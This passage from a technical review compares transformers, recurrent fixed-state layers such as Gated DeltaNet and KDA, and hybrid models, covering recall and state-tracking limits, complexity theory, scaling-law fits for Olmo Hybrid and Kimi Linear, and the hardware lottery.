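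The transformer also learned to copy text from its context during ordinary training, but a comparable fixed-state model didn't learn this reliably. After further training on copying, the fixed-state model could reproduce long passages accurately, so it already had enough memory. Ordinary training may have done little to teach it to use that memory, because so few tokens in the training text require recall.

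Lindqvist and Orvieto therefore changed the last fifth of training. They repeated some sentences within the context and gave extra weight to predictions that benefit from distant text. Together, these changes removed the deficit on distant recall tokens without changing the architecture or the number of training tokens. General language modelling got slightly worse. The transformer had only the standard training, and might also have improved with these changes. But the result makes it likely that part of the recall gap at these lengths comes from the training recipe.

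### Following a series of swaps

Transformers are weak at state tracking, a task in which a model has to keep track of something's current state through a long series of ordered updates. The shell game is a simple example. A performer swaps cups two at a time, and the player has to know where the ball ends up. Swapping cups 1 and 2 and then cups 2 and 3 gives a different result from doing the same swaps in reverse order.

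A transformer with 32 layers performs 32 rounds of computation whether its input has 100 tokens or 100,000. In each round, attention takes averages, which aren't sensitive to order in the way that a chain of swaps requires. Position vectors encode which swap came first, but the effect of each swap depends on the result of all the earlier ones, and the model must compute that result in a fixed number of rounds.

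Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, makes this more exact. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve, however long the input is. These circuits may get wider as the input grows, and their gates can turn on when enough of their inputs are on. Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2023 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0. The class NC1 allows the number of layers to grow with the logarithm of the input length, but each gate has only two inputs.

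TC0 lies inside NC1, and theorists expect NC1 to be larger. David Barrington showed in 1986 that every problem in NC1 can be translated into a series of swaps among five objects. If a fixed-depth transformer could track such swaps over sequences of any length, all of NC1 would lie inside TC0. So if the two classes differ, no such transformer exists, whatever its width or training data.

An LSTM can do this in principle, because it can store the current arrangement and update it at each token. The first Mamba, whose memory entries only fade separately, has the same limit as the transformer. Layers with the delta rule need a small change to avoid this limit.

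### A negative eigenvalue

The part of the delta rule that erases old content is the matrix $I - \beta kk^{\mathsf T}$, with $\beta$ usually between 0 and 1. Take $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. With $\beta = 1$, the matrix is

$$I - kk^{\mathsf T} = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Applied to a memory of $(3, 5)$, it gives $(4, 4)$, which no longer shows which number was where. With $\beta = 2$, the matrix becomes

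$$I - 2kk^{\mathsf T} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

This turns $(3, 5)$ into $(5, 3)$, an exact swap.

An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a direction that it doesn't turn. Here the eigenvalue along $(1, -1)$ is $1 - \beta$, which scales the difference between the two entries. A swap reverses the sign of that difference, so it needs an eigenvalue of $-1$. When $\beta$ is at most 1, the eigenvalue can't be negative, so the layer can shrink the difference but not reverse it. Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues therefore proposed letting $\beta$ go up to 2, which adds almost no computation.

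In practice a network approaches $\beta = 2$ without reaching it. At $\beta = 1.98$, the factor is $-0.98$, and after 100 swaps of the same pair only about 13 percent of the original difference remains. *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work showing that such errors can build up over long texts because linear recurrent layers have limited ability to correct them.

Gated DeltaNet needs only one layer if each token stands for a single swap, but it needs more if a token can stand for any rearrangement. Siems and colleagues reduced the number of layers needed with Complex KDA, which also allows negative values in KDA's decay rates. Each negative rate acts as a reflection, and two reflections make a rotation, so the layer can rotate its memory in a single step.

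| Updates to track | Layers that suffice in Gated DeltaNet with $\beta$ up to 2 | Layers that suffice in Complex KDA |
|---|---|---|
| Flips between two states | 1 | 1 |
| Steps around a circle of more than two positions | 2 | 1 |
| Any rearrangement of four objects | 4 | 1 |
| Any rearrangement of five or more objects | 4 | 3 |

A single Gated DeltaNet layer with fixed-precision numbers cannot compute anything below the first row of the table. State tracking therefore depends on depth in recurrent models too, but a few layers are enough for text of any length.

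### A task that needs both abilities

Merrill and colleagues combined the two limits in a task called state-based recall. It could occur in ordinary computer code, as in this small example:

```
bits = [0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0]
a, b, c, d, e = 4, 0, 3, 5, 1
a, c = c, a
a, b = b, a
assert bits[a] == _
```

The model has to fill in the blank. The first swap changes `a` from 4 to 3, and the second changes it to 0. Python counts list positions from 0, so the answer is the first bit, which is 0. A model that ignored the swaps, or applied them in reverse order, would answer 1. In the general task, the list and the series of swaps can be any length.

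Merrill and colleagues proved that a hybrid model can solve this task. Its delta-rule layers can track the five variables, and attention can then look up the right bit. Attention can also go first, retrieving the five candidate bits for the delta-rule layers to swap. A recurrent model of fixed size can't solve the task on its own because it can't store an unlimited list, and neither can a transformer if TC0 and NC1 differ, because it can't follow the swaps.

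Small trained models behaved largely as the theorem predicts. "Full range" in the table means Gated DeltaNet layers with $\beta$ up to 2, and "half range" means $\beta$ up to 1.

| Model | Tracking 128 updates (chance 20%) | Recall from 128 bits (chance 50%) | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Falls quickly with length | Near perfect | Gets worse with length |
| Gated DeltaNet, full range | Near perfect | 68% | Gets worse with length |
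| Gated DeltaNet, half range | 22% | 67% | Weak |
| Hybrid, full range | Near perfect | Perfect | Near perfect |
| Hybrid, half range | 36% | Perfect | 57% |

For the tasks with swaps, Merrill and colleagues also trained the models on programs that revealed some intermediate values, so the results show what the models can learn with help. The recall failure is odd because 128 bits would fit into eight 16-bit numbers, so Gated DeltaNet can't have reached the storage limit described by the counting argument. Like Lindqvist and Orvieto's language models, it seems to have had trouble learning to store and retrieve the information.

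### Do the limits apply in practice?

These theorems apply to texts of unlimited length, but real models have a maximum length. For any given maximum, designers could build a recurrent model with enough memory for the list or a transformer with enough layers for the swaps. The number of layers needed grows slowly, because a network can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. 1,000 swaps take 10 rounds, and a million take 20. Large transformers have dozens of layers, which may be enough for this method at realistic lengths, though they may not learn it in training. A recurrent model's memory has to grow faster, because storing twice as many facts takes about twice as much memory.

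The transformer's limit also rests on an unproved conjecture, TC0 ≠ NC1, whereas the recall limit needs only a counting argument. The entry *TC0 wires* in an online problem list still listed the conjecture as open in August 2026. One way to prove it is to find a large enough lower bound on the number of connections that fixed-depth circuits need for a problem as hard as any in NC1. Researchers have a bound of similar form for an easier problem, but it is too weak. The conjecture may be settled soon. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes a week in November in which AI systems settled several famous questions in the field, including a lower bound for matrix multiplication that he had expected to be almost as hard to prove as P ≠ NP.

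The proofs also idealise the networks by letting numerical precision grow with the logarithm of the text's length and by having the hybrid's attention put all its weight on the highest-scoring tokens. Real softmax attention always gives some weight to the rest. The impossibility results still hold at lower precision, so the idealisations mostly affect the claim that hybrids succeed at every length.

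The most important qualification for transformers is that they can write out their reasoning. A transformer that has to answer immediately must follow all the swaps in a fixed number of rounds. If it can write down the five values after each swap, each new step needs only the latest values and the next swap, so the number of sequential steps grows with the number of swaps. This requires more output, about 5,000 values for 1,000 swaps.

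Blank tokens let a transformer do more work in parallel, but Merrill and Sabharwal showed that the transformer remains within TC0. A hybrid with enough blank tokens can solve every problem in NC1, including evaluating a long nested formula of ANDs and ORs.

A recurrent model that has lost part of a list can't recover it by writing out its reasoning, because what it writes comes from its memory. It would have to read the source again. According to Merrill and colleagues, proofs that models with written reasoning can run any algorithm also rely on recall. The limit on recall is therefore the harder of the two to get around when the model is in use.

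### The cost on ordinary text

Imperfect recall has little effect on average loss. In Lindqvist and Orvieto's study, recall tokens made up 1.7 percent of the text. The fixed-state models had an extra loss of 0.12 to 0.22 per recall token, which adds only 0.002 to 0.004 to their average loss. Increasing the size of Lahoti and colleagues' transformer from 880 million to 1.5 billion parameters reduced its loss by about 20 times that amount.

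These figures also suggest that recall no longer explains most of the difference in loss. It accounts for about 7 percent of DeltaNet's deficit, 16 percent of Gated Linear Attention's and 20 percent of Gated DeltaNet's, though rounding could raise the last figure to about a third. KDA had a slightly lower average loss than the transformer despite its worse recall. Arora and colleagues studied earlier designs, on text where recall tokens were 6.4 percent of the total. Recall might explain more of the difference in contexts much longer than the 4,096 tokens that Lindqvist and Orvieto used.

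State tracking had even less effect in the available tests. Merrill and colleagues limited $\beta$ to 1 in language models with about a billion parameters, which removed the state-tracking ability that was essential in the synthetic tests. The error on text from maths, code and question tests still fell slightly, from 0.677 to 0.674 bits per byte for pure Gated DeltaNet and from 0.669 to 0.667 for the hybrid. Siems and colleagues found that Complex KDA performed about the same as ordinary KDA in language modelling, with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens.

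Merrill and colleagues nevertheless argue that greater computing ability should improve scaling. They extend the quantization model, in which a network learns a long list of separate skills, by assuming that an architecture can't fully express a share $\varepsilon$ of them. The network might approximate those skills with a large lookup table, which takes $C'$ parameters per skill instead of $C$. The average cost of a skill is then

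$$C + \varepsilon\,(C' - C)$$

If 5 percent of skills need ten times as many parameters in the weaker design, that design needs 1.45 times as many parameters overall to reach the same loss at every scale, which means a worse coefficient but the same exponent. If the network can't fully learn those skills even with a lookup table, its loss levels off at a higher value. Merrill and colleagues saw no clear sign of a higher floor in their experiments, and they acknowledge the result for $\beta$ may conflict with their explanation.

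Their model also assumes that rare skills are no more likely than common ones to be impossible for an architecture to express. This may be wrong, since a skill such as tracking variables through a long program is both rare and hard to express. If the assumption is wrong, the weaker architecture would fall further behind as models grew and began to learn rarer skills, and experiments with billion-parameter models could easily miss the effect.

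## Do models that mix attention with other layers scale better?

A hybrid model combines full-attention layers with fixed-state layers, so in principle it can both recall exact details and track a changing state. Several groups have trained hybrids and transformers on the same data. The transformers usually needed between 1.1 and a little over 2 times as much compute as the hybrids to reach a given loss, but there is little sign that this ratio grows with scale.

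### Olmo Hybrid beside Olmo 3

In the largest of these comparisons, Merrill and colleagues at AI2 trained Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model, on up to 6 trillion tokens. It has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer. They compared it with Olmo 3, a transformer of nearly the same size trained with about as much compute, roughly $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ operations.

Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's loss on Common Crawl, a collection of web pages, after training on 35 percent fewer tokens, and matched its MMLU score with 49 percent fewer. The two models use about the same amount of compute per token, so Olmo 3 needed about 1.5 times as much compute to reach the same loss and about twice as much to reach the same MMLU score.

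However, Merrill and colleagues replaced only Olmo 3's local attention layers, which make up three quarters of its layers and attend only to the last 4,096 tokens. Both models have full attention in the remaining quarter. The experiment therefore shows that Gated DeltaNet works better than local attention when combined with full attention. It doesn't compare a hybrid with a model that has full attention in every layer.

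The gains also varied by subject and by stage of training. The table shows Olmo Hybrid's score minus Olmo 3's, in percentage points.

| Group of tests | After main pretraining | After training on selected material | Final base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +3.7 | +1.4 | +0.5 |
| Code | -2.5 | +0.8 | +1.5 |
| Science, multiple choice | +3.4 | +3.6 | +3.8 |
| Other subjects, multiple choice | +3.6 | +3.1 | +2.2 |
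| General questions | -1.7 | +2.3 | +0.4 |

The first column is the fairest comparison, and there the hybrid was worse at code and general questions. In the second stage, Merrill and colleagues doubled the batch size, changed the data slightly and merged the results of two runs, so the architecture may not explain all of the later improvement. The hybrid's lead was steadiest on multiple-choice questions. MMLU uses that format, so the 49 percent saving was measured on one of the hybrid's strongest kinds of test.

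On the long-context test RULER, Olmo Hybrid scored 3 points lower than the comparison model at 4,096 tokens and 6 points higher at about 64,000 when both models used the same method of adapting to long texts. With a different method, its lead at about 64,000 tokens rose to 14 points.

Merrill and colleagues then applied Olmo 3's recipe for turning a base model into an assistant. After the last stage, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the hybrid was 13 points ahead on a test of chat quality, but 12 points behind on a set of hard reasoning tasks and 10 and 13 points behind on two sets of competition maths problems. These losses may have more to do with the recipe than the architecture, since AI2 had developed the recipe for a transformer. Some of the software's standard speed settings also lowered scores sharply, apparently because small rounding errors built up as the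 Gated DeltaNet layers updated their memory. Storing that memory at higher precision restored similar scores.

### The scaling study behind the model

Before the large run, Merrill and colleagues trained the hybrid at the same seven sizes as the transformer and the pure Gated DeltaNet, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained each model on up to 160 tokens per parameter and measured its loss at five points, which gave 35 measurements per design. They then fitted the Chinchilla formula, $L = E + A/N^{\alpha} + B/D^{\beta}$, to each design's measurements separately.

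| Design | Size exponent $\alpha$ | Data exponent $\beta$ | Implied compute exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.115 |
| Hybrid | 0.226 | 0.219 | 0.111 |
| Pure Gated DeltaNet | 0.183 | 0.227 | 0.101 |

The uncertainties were too wide to distinguish these exponents. Merrill and colleagues therefore set both exponents to 0.22 for all three designs and refitted the other constants. The data coefficient $B$ was then 83.7 for the hybrid, with a 95 percent interval of 80.2 to 87.1, and 94.9 for the transformer, with an interval of 88.7 to 102.0. The intervals for $A$ overlapped, and the difference in $E$ was inconclusive too. If only $B$ differs, the transformer needs

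$$\left(\frac{94.9}{83.7}\right)^{1/0.22} \approx 1.8$$

times as many tokens as the hybrid at every scale. This is a constant advantage, but the fit could hardly have found anything else, because it assumed equal exponents.

The separate fits give a forecast more favorable to the hybrid. To reach a loss of 2.474, a transformer with 1 billion parameters would need 1.3 times as many tokens as a hybrid of that size, and one with 70 billion would need 1.9 times as many. The forecast saving in total compute also grows with scale. This growth has to come from the lower irreducible loss in the hybrid's fit, because the hybrid's implied compute exponent is slightly lower than the transformer's. That term is the hardest to estimate from small models. At $10^{22}$ operations, the fits predict that the hybrid's loss will be 0.042 lower than the transformer's, but the 95 percent interval runs from 0.14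 lower to 0.06 higher.

The formula predicted the loss of both 7-billion-parameter models to within 0.3 percent. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, it predicted a loss of 2.05, but the actual loss was 2.02. That error is as large as the hybrid's lead over Olmo 3 at 7 billion parameters, so the formula isn't accurate enough to show whether the hybrid keeps that lead at larger sizes.

Scores on text from maths, code and question-answering tests suggest that the hybrid's lead shrinks as models grow. The hybrid was ahead by 0.078 bits per byte at 60 million parameters, 0.030 at 760 million and 0.013 at 1 billion. These figures slightly overstate the hybrid's advantage, because the hybrid labelled 760 million has 948 million parameters.

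### Can expressive power explain the gain?

Merrill and colleagues attribute the hybrid's advantage to the wider range of computations it can express. In their version of the quantization model, skills that an architecture can't express take extra parameters or examples to approximate. A more expressive network can use the saved parameters to learn other skills, including ones the weaker architecture could also have learned. That would explain why being able to track variables might improve a model's score on history questions.

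Their own results don't support this last step. They conclude that the data fit best if inexpressible skills need more examples but no more parameters, in which case a more expressive network would free no parameters for other skills. Needing fewer examples of variable tracking doesn't help the network learn history sooner either, because the quantization model assumes that each token involves exactly one skill. The average loss still falls, but only because the network does better on the hard skills themselves.

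It is possible to estimate how many such skills there would have to be. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of skills that the transformer can't express, let $r$ be how many times more examples each of them needs, and suppose the hybrid can express everything. The ratio of the two data coefficients should then be

$$1 + \varepsilon\,(r^{0.22} - 1) = \frac{94.9}{83.7} \approx 1.13$$

If $r$ is 100, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.08, so about one skill in thirteen would have to be beyond the transformer's ability. If $r$ is 1,000, the share is about one in 27. That seems high for ordinary text, though nobody has counted how many such skills it requires.

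Experiments that change only the expressive power are a more direct test, and they mostly count against the explanation. Limiting $\beta$ to 1, which removes the ability to swap stored items, didn't hurt Merrill and colleagues' hybrid at 1 billion parameters. Siems and colleagues trained hybrids with two kinds of fixed-state layer, KDA and the more expressive Complex KDA, at 30 combinations of model size and training length. The KDA hybrids had the lower loss in 26 of them. The differences were tiny, at most about 0.004, but the theory predicts that the Complex KDA hybrids would have the lower loss.

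The hybrids in *Every Attention Matters* (Han, Tang and colleagues, 2025), from Ant Group's Ling Team, are another awkward case. They use linear attention whose memory fades at a fixed rate, so it can't track a series of swaps any better than a transformer can. Throughout the tested range of compute, the hybrids still had a lower loss than models with softmax attention in every layer.

One result does fit the theory. Hybrids with Mamba-2, which also lacks the delta rule, beat Merrill and colleagues' transformer at most sizes but fell behind it at 1 billion parameters (0.698 against 0.682 bits per byte), while the Gated DeltaNet hybrid stayed ahead. Merrill and colleagues also note that Gated DeltaNet might have some other expressive advantage even with $\beta$ limited to 1. Such an advantage would save the explanation, but nobody has proved that it exists. Hybrids can provably solve problems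 that neither component can solve alone, but the connection between that theorem and the scaling results is still speculative.

### Kimi Linear

In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues at Moonshot AI (2025) tested a hybrid against a model with full attention in every layer. The hybrid had three KDA layers for each full-attention layer. The full-attention layers in both designs used multi-head latent attention, which stores a compressed version of the keys and values but still gives access to every earlier token. All the models were mixtures of experts with the same sparsity.

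For the scaling curves, they trained each design at five sizes, from 653 million to 1.7 billion active parameters, on 39 billion to 128 billion tokens. They tuned the settings for the transformer and reused them for the hybrid, which if anything favors the transformer. The fitted curves, which also appear in a Chinese translation of the paper, *Kimi 线性* (2026), are

$$L_{\text{transformer}} = 2.3092\,C^{-0.0536}, \qquad L_{\text{hybrid}} = 2.2879\,C^{-0.0527}$$

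with $C$ in units of $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ operations. Zhang and colleagues report a compute gain of about 1.16. Setting the two losses equal gives the transformer's compute divided by the hybrid's:

$$1.19\,C^{-0.017}$$

The experiments used about 1.8 to 15 of these units by the formula $6ND$, so the gain falls from 1.18 at the smallest budget to 1.14 at the largest. The reported 1.16 is right for the middle of the range. If the curves held at larger budgets, they would meet at around $2.6 \times 10^{24}$ operations, and the transformer would be better beyond that point.

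That forecast deserves little trust, because the experiments cover less than a tenfold range of compute and the curves leave out the irreducible loss, as the simple power laws in the xLSTM study did. If the true irreducible loss is about 1.5, this omission alone would explain the whole difference between the exponents, and the hybrid's advantage would be constant rather than growing.

Zhang and colleagues then trained larger models, with 48 billion total and 3 billion active parameters, on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. Each run used about $2.5 \times 10^{22}$ operations, roughly 20 times the largest budget in the scaling study.

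| Test | Full attention | Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet | Hybrid with KDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 71.6 | 72.2 | 73.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 83.7 | 81.7 | 83.9 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 54.7 | 54.1 | 54.7 |
| Code (EvalPlus) | 59.5 | 63.1 | 60.2 |
| Average of long-context tests | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

Zhang and colleagues' KDA hybrid matched or beat the transformer on every pretraining test they reported, though its lead in maths was negligible. Their Gated DeltaNet hybrid had more mixed results and was slightly behind the transformer on long texts. So the type of fixed-state layer mattered about as much as the choice to use a hybrid at all. The KDA hybrid also improved faster than the transformer when the team trained both further on maths problems with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

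Part of the hybrid's gain in pretraining may come from a small convolution in each KDA layer, which mixes a few neighbouring tokens and could also be added to a transformer. According to *Kimi Linear*, removing the convolution raised perplexity on the validation text from 5.65 to 5.70, compared with 5.77 for the transformer. The convolution therefore accounts for about 40 percent of the hybrid's lead in that test.

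Regardless of its loss, the hybrid runs faster than the transformer on long texts and needs up to 75 percent less memory for keys and values. When Zhang and colleagues used the freed memory to serve more requests at once, the hybrid produced each new token in 1.84 milliseconds with a text of 1 million tokens, compared with 11.48 for the transformer. With a single request, it was 2.2 times as fast. The two took about the same time to read prompts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

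### Does the advantage grow with compute?

Siems and colleagues published the most useful numbers on this question. They trained three designs at six sizes: KDA models, ordinary transformers, and hybrids with three KDA layers per attention layer. Each model was trained on 6 billion to 50 billion tokens, and the largest runs used about 300 times as much compute as the smallest. The researchers adjusted the feed-forward stages to give all three designs nearly the same number of parameters at each size, and took the learning rates and batch sizes from another group's extensive tuning of transformers.

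The table gives the losses after 50 billion tokens. The last column is based on the hybrid's loss after 20 billion tokens. It shows how many times as many tokens the transformer needed to reach that loss, estimated by interpolating between the published losses.

| Parameters | Transformer | Pure KDA | Hybrid | Extra tokens for the transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 million | 2.805 | 2.797 | 2.781 | 1.7 times |
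| 124 million | 2.549 | 2.529 | 2.515 | 1.8 times |
| 302 million | 2.388 | 2.344 | 2.332 | 2.3 times |
| 588 million | 2.277 | 2.239 | 2.228 | 1.7 times |
| 983 million | 2.207 | 2.169 | 2.157 | 1.7 times |
| 1.7 billion | 2.137 | 2.105 | 2.097 | 1.5 times |

The hybrid had the lowest loss at every size. Its advantage in tokens peaked at 302 million parameters and was smallest at 1.7 billion. The advantage clearly did not grow with size, but the results are too uneven to prove that it declined, since there was only one run per configuration and the settings changed from size to size. Replacing a quarter of the KDA layers with attention helped less at the largest size, where it lowered the loss by 0.008, than at the smallest, where it lowered the loss by 0.017.

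The size of the gain depends considerably on the baseline. The transformer in the table normalises its queries and keys before comparing them, a common technique that keeps the scores from growing too large. Siems and colleagues also trained a transformer without this normalisation, and at 1.7 billion parameters it needed about 2.1 times as many tokens as the hybrid, while the normalised one needed 1.5 times as many. The normalised transformer was a strong baseline, because its loss came within 0.002 of the lowest that the other group's tuning had found at that size.

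*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found no gain in loss from mixing attention with other layers. It compared a full transformer with six designs that alternate full attention with a layer that needs less compute. Three of them used local attention, and the others used Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet or linear attention with a fixed decay. The researchers fitted scaling laws to models with up to 65 million parameters, not counting token embeddings, and checked them on models with 104 million. At 480 million parameters, the predicted losses of all seven designs were nearly the same, and a transformer and one local-attention model trained at that size confirmed the prediction.

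Long training may explain part of the disagreement. Qiao and colleagues trained their models on 100 to 1,000 tokens per parameter. In Siems and colleagues' results, the hybrid's lead at 47 million parameters fell from 0.034 after 6 billion tokens to 0.024 after 50 billion, which is more than 1,000 tokens per parameter. At 983 million parameters, the lead didn't shrink with longer training, but those models were trained on only about 50 tokens per parameter. At larger scale, Olmo Hybrid kept its lead after more than 800 tokens per parameter, which counts against this explanation, although the model it was compared with used local attention.

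Hybrids seem to have a better scaling coefficient. Their advantage stays roughly constant in some tests and shrinks in others. The only prediction that it will grow comes from the least certain part of Merrill and colleagues' analysis.

### How much attention is enough?

Two groups varied the mix of attention and other layers while keeping the rest of the design nearly fixed. *Kimi Linear* reports a test of different ratios in a model with 16 layers and 653 million active parameters. Merrill and colleagues tested several model sizes, and the table shows their results at 1 billion parameters. Lower is better in both columns.

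| Fixed-state layers per attention layer | KDA hybrid, validation perplexity | Gated DeltaNet hybrid, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (attention in every layer) | 5.77 | 0.682 |
| 1 | 5.66 | 0.674 |
| 3 | 5.65 | 0.669 |
| 7 | 5.70 | 0.675 |
| 15 | 5.82 | Not tested |
| No attention | Not tested | 0.677 |

A three-to-one ratio was best in both tests, but changing the ratio made very little difference. A 16-layer model with 15 KDA layers and one attention layer had only slightly worse perplexity than the full transformer. The position of the attention layers mattered even less. Merrill and colleagues found that spreading them evenly gave 0.669, and concentrating them mostly in the middle gave 0.672.

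Han and colleagues found that seven linear layers per attention layer did well at large compute budgets. They chose that ratio for a model with 104 billion total parameters and a ratio of four to one for a model with 16 billion. The larger model has 32 layers and the smaller one 20, so both have four attention layers, as does the best 16-layer Kimi model. Larger models may need a smaller share of attention, or the number of attention layers may matter more than their share, and these experiments don't separate the two possibilities.

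Loss is a poor guide to how much attention a model needs, because few tokens in ordinary text depend on exact recall. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured recall directly in *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*. They trained 72 models, half with 340 million parameters on 20 billion tokens and half with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The models covered six types of fixed-state layer, each used alone and mixed with attention, with 24, 12, 6 or 3 fixed-state layers per attention layer.

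General language ability hardly changed with the ratio of fixed-state layers to attention layers. At the smaller size, the best version of each type averaged between 43.6 and 45.6 percent on six standard tests, compared with 44.4 percent for the transformer. Recall, measured with RULER, improved significantly as the share of attention grew. Wang and colleagues recommend three to six fixed-state layers per attention layer for recall like a transformer's. They also found that the fixed-state layer that performed best alone didn't necessarily make the best hybrid, so a ranking of attention-free models is an unreliable guide for designing hybrids.

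The same split is larger in Siems and colleagues' models with 1.3 billion parameters. Replacing a quarter of the KDA layers with full attention barely changed the average score on common-sense tests, which went from 54.1 to 53.9 percent. But accuracy rose from 50 to 65 percent on one test of extracting facts from documents, and from 30 to 65 percent on another.

In most of these tests, therefore, models with full attention in only a minority of layers have matched or beaten a transformer. That undermines the idea that scaling requires attention in every layer, but it doesn't show that attention is dispensable, since all the successful hybrids keep some and recall suffers when the share gets too low. Local attention doesn't seem to be an adequate substitute for full attention. RecurrentGemma, a 9-billion-parameter Google model, combines recurrent layers with attention to roughly the last 2,000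 tokens. Merrill and colleagues measured its RULER score at 4,096 tokens as 45 percent, against 93 percent for Olmo Hybrid, though RecurrentGemma had trained on only a third as much text.

### Which layers do the remembering?

The hybrids that Qiao and colleagues tested seem to rely mostly on their full-attention layers for long-range recall, even though fixed-state layers can in principle carry information from any distance. When the researchers limited the full-attention layers of the trained models to roughly the last 2,000 tokens, predictions that depend on long contexts became much worse in every hybrid. Limiting the other layers in the same way changed very little, even for Gated DeltaNet.

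They also hid a fact in a long text and trained a simple classifier to identify it from each model's vectors after each layer. The classifier's accuracy rose almost entirely at full-attention layers in the middle of the network. The models were small and had equal numbers of the two kinds of layer, so a hybrid with fewer attention layers might rely more on its fixed-state memory.

The layers mixed with full attention still affected how quickly the full-attention layers learned to retrieve. Models with a local-attention window of 2,048 tokens learned long-range retrieval later than those with a window of 128. Qiao and colleagues attribute this to the large window already containing most of what the model needs to predict the next token, so looking further back improves its predictions only slightly. With enough training, the differences mostly disappeared.

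This suggests another explanation for Olmo Hybrid's results on long texts. Merrill and colleagues credit the recurrent layers, but they also removed local attention with a large window, and that attention may have held back retrieval in Olmo 3. However, if the pattern from small models carries over, Olmo 3 was trained long enough that this effect should have faded.

Position encoding accounts for more of the advantage on long texts. Most current transformers rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, which tends to work badly on texts longer than those seen in training. Fixed-state layers are sensitive to order without this rotation, so a hybrid can drop it from its attention layers. Zhang and colleagues' KDA hybrid averaged 51.8 on long-context tests with the rotation, slightly below the transformer's 52.2, and 54.5 without it. Olmo Hybrid's lead of 14 points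 on RULER likewise depended on removing the rotation. Qiao and colleagues got a clear improvement from the same change in a model that mixes full attention with small local windows and has no recurrent layers.

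## Did self-attention win because of its design, the hardware or the tuning?

Attention-free and hybrid models now match transformers on average loss in many tests, but transformers led on text for years after 2017. That lead could have come from the design of self-attention, its fit with the available hardware, or the effort researchers put into tuning it.

These explanations imply different results for a rival such as the LSTM. If the design matters most, an LSTM that trains as fast as a transformer and has equally good settings should still fall behind as both grow. If the hardware matters most, an LSTM that can process a whole text in parallel should do about as well as a transformer. If tuning matters most, the LSTM's deficit should shrink as researchers improve its settings, even on the same chips.

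### A short path between tokens

The argument from design is that extra compute lowers the loss predictably only when nothing else limits the network. A recurrent network is limited by its fixed-size memory and by a training signal that has to travel back through every update between two related tokens. Over 1,000 tokens, a signal that shrinks by 1 percent at each update falls to about 0.004 percent of its original size, while one that grows by 1 percent at each update grows to about 21,000 times its original size.

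Self-attention removes both limits, because it keeps every earlier token and connects any two of them in one step. The transformer's shortcuts do a similar job across layers, so the network can be made deeper without losing the signal. On this view, a new architecture should mainly remove whatever would stop the network from scaling, and a slightly lower loss in small tests matters less.

The early history of attention supports this argument. Quanta Magazine's *Is ‘Attention’ the Essence of Intelligence?* (2026) traces the current AI boom to 2014, when Dzmitry Bahdanau, an intern at the University of Montreal, was working on machine translation. Recurrent translation networks of the time compressed the whole source sentence into one vector, and attention gave them access to individual words. Researchers adopted it because it improved the translations. It didn't make the networks faster to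 train, since they still read the words in order.

When Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrence three years later, translation quality improved and training became faster. Their English-to-German translations beat the best earlier results by more than 2 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Their English-to-French model trained in 3.5 days on eight GPUs, using a small fraction of the computation that the best earlier models needed. Because both gains came from the same change, we can't tell from this result how much was due to the design and how much to the hardware.

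*Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) separates the two limits. It describes a way to train a recurrent network without sending the signal back through the chain of updates. One transformer learns to compress the text so far into a fixed-size memory, and a second learns to predict the rest of the text from that memory. The recurrent network then learns a simpler task, producing the next memory from the current one and the next token, and it can train on all the steps in parallel. A shorter second phase runs the network step by step and corrects the errors that build up.

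On artificial tasks such as copying a string, recurrent networks did better with this method than with ordinary training in every setting. Longer sequences made little difference with this method, whereas ordinary training worked poorly on them even when the task was simple. Only looking up values by their keys stayed difficult. The long path therefore seems to explain much of the trouble recurrent networks have learning from distant tokens, and the fixed memory may explain the rest. But the networks were small, the language test used simple stories spelled out one character at a time, and the method still needs self-attention during training.

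### Matrix multiplication and the hardware lottery

GPUs are fastest at multiplying large matrices. Multiplying two matrices with $n$ rows and $n$ columns takes about $2n^3$ operations on $2n^2$ numbers, so the chip does about $n$ operations for each number it fetches from memory. An LSTM's gates multiply vectors entry by entry, which takes one operation for every two numbers, so the chip spends most of this step waiting for data. Many chips also have special units for matrix multiplication. On Nvidia's A100, these can be about 16 times as fast as the ordinary units, according to *Gated Linear Attention Transformers with Hardware-Efficient Training* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023).

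Most of the work in self-attention is large matrix multiplication. One multiplication compares all the queries with all the keys, and another averages the values. An LSTM also multiplies matrices, but it can process only one token of each text at a time, so it does the work in thousands of small steps.

Hooker (2020) coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. One of Hooker's main examples is deep neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time were bad at matrix multiplication. Deep networks became successful only after researchers started to train them on graphics chips (GPUs) designed for video games. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats.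 A year later, another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

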